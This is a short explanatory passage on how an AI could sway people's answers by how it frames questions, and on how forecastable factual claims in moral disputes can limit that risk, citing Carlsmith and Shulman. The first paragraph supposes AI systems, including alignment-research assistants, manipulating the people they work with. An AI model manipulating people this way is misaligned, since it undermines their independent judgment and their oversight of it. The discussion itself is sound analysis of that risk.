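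An AI might be unable to avoid influencing us even if it wanted to. Carlsmith imagines an AI that can predict people will give one answer if it explains a question one way, and the opposite answer if it explains it another way. Asking people which explanation is fair raises the same problem, because the AI also has to choose how to word that question. He considers manipulation one of the few philosophical problems we can't safely postpone, since even the AIs that help with alignment research will be in a position to manipulate the people they work with.

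The danger is smaller where a dispute about values contains factual claims that people can check. Shulman recalls that opponents of letting women into various professions predicted that society would suffer in ways it did not. An AI with a good forecasting record could have exposed those predictions as false at the time, and people could have tested its forecasts against what happened. Many moral disputes include such claims, but the dispute about average utilitarianism has few, because its supporters and critics already agree about what the theory implies.
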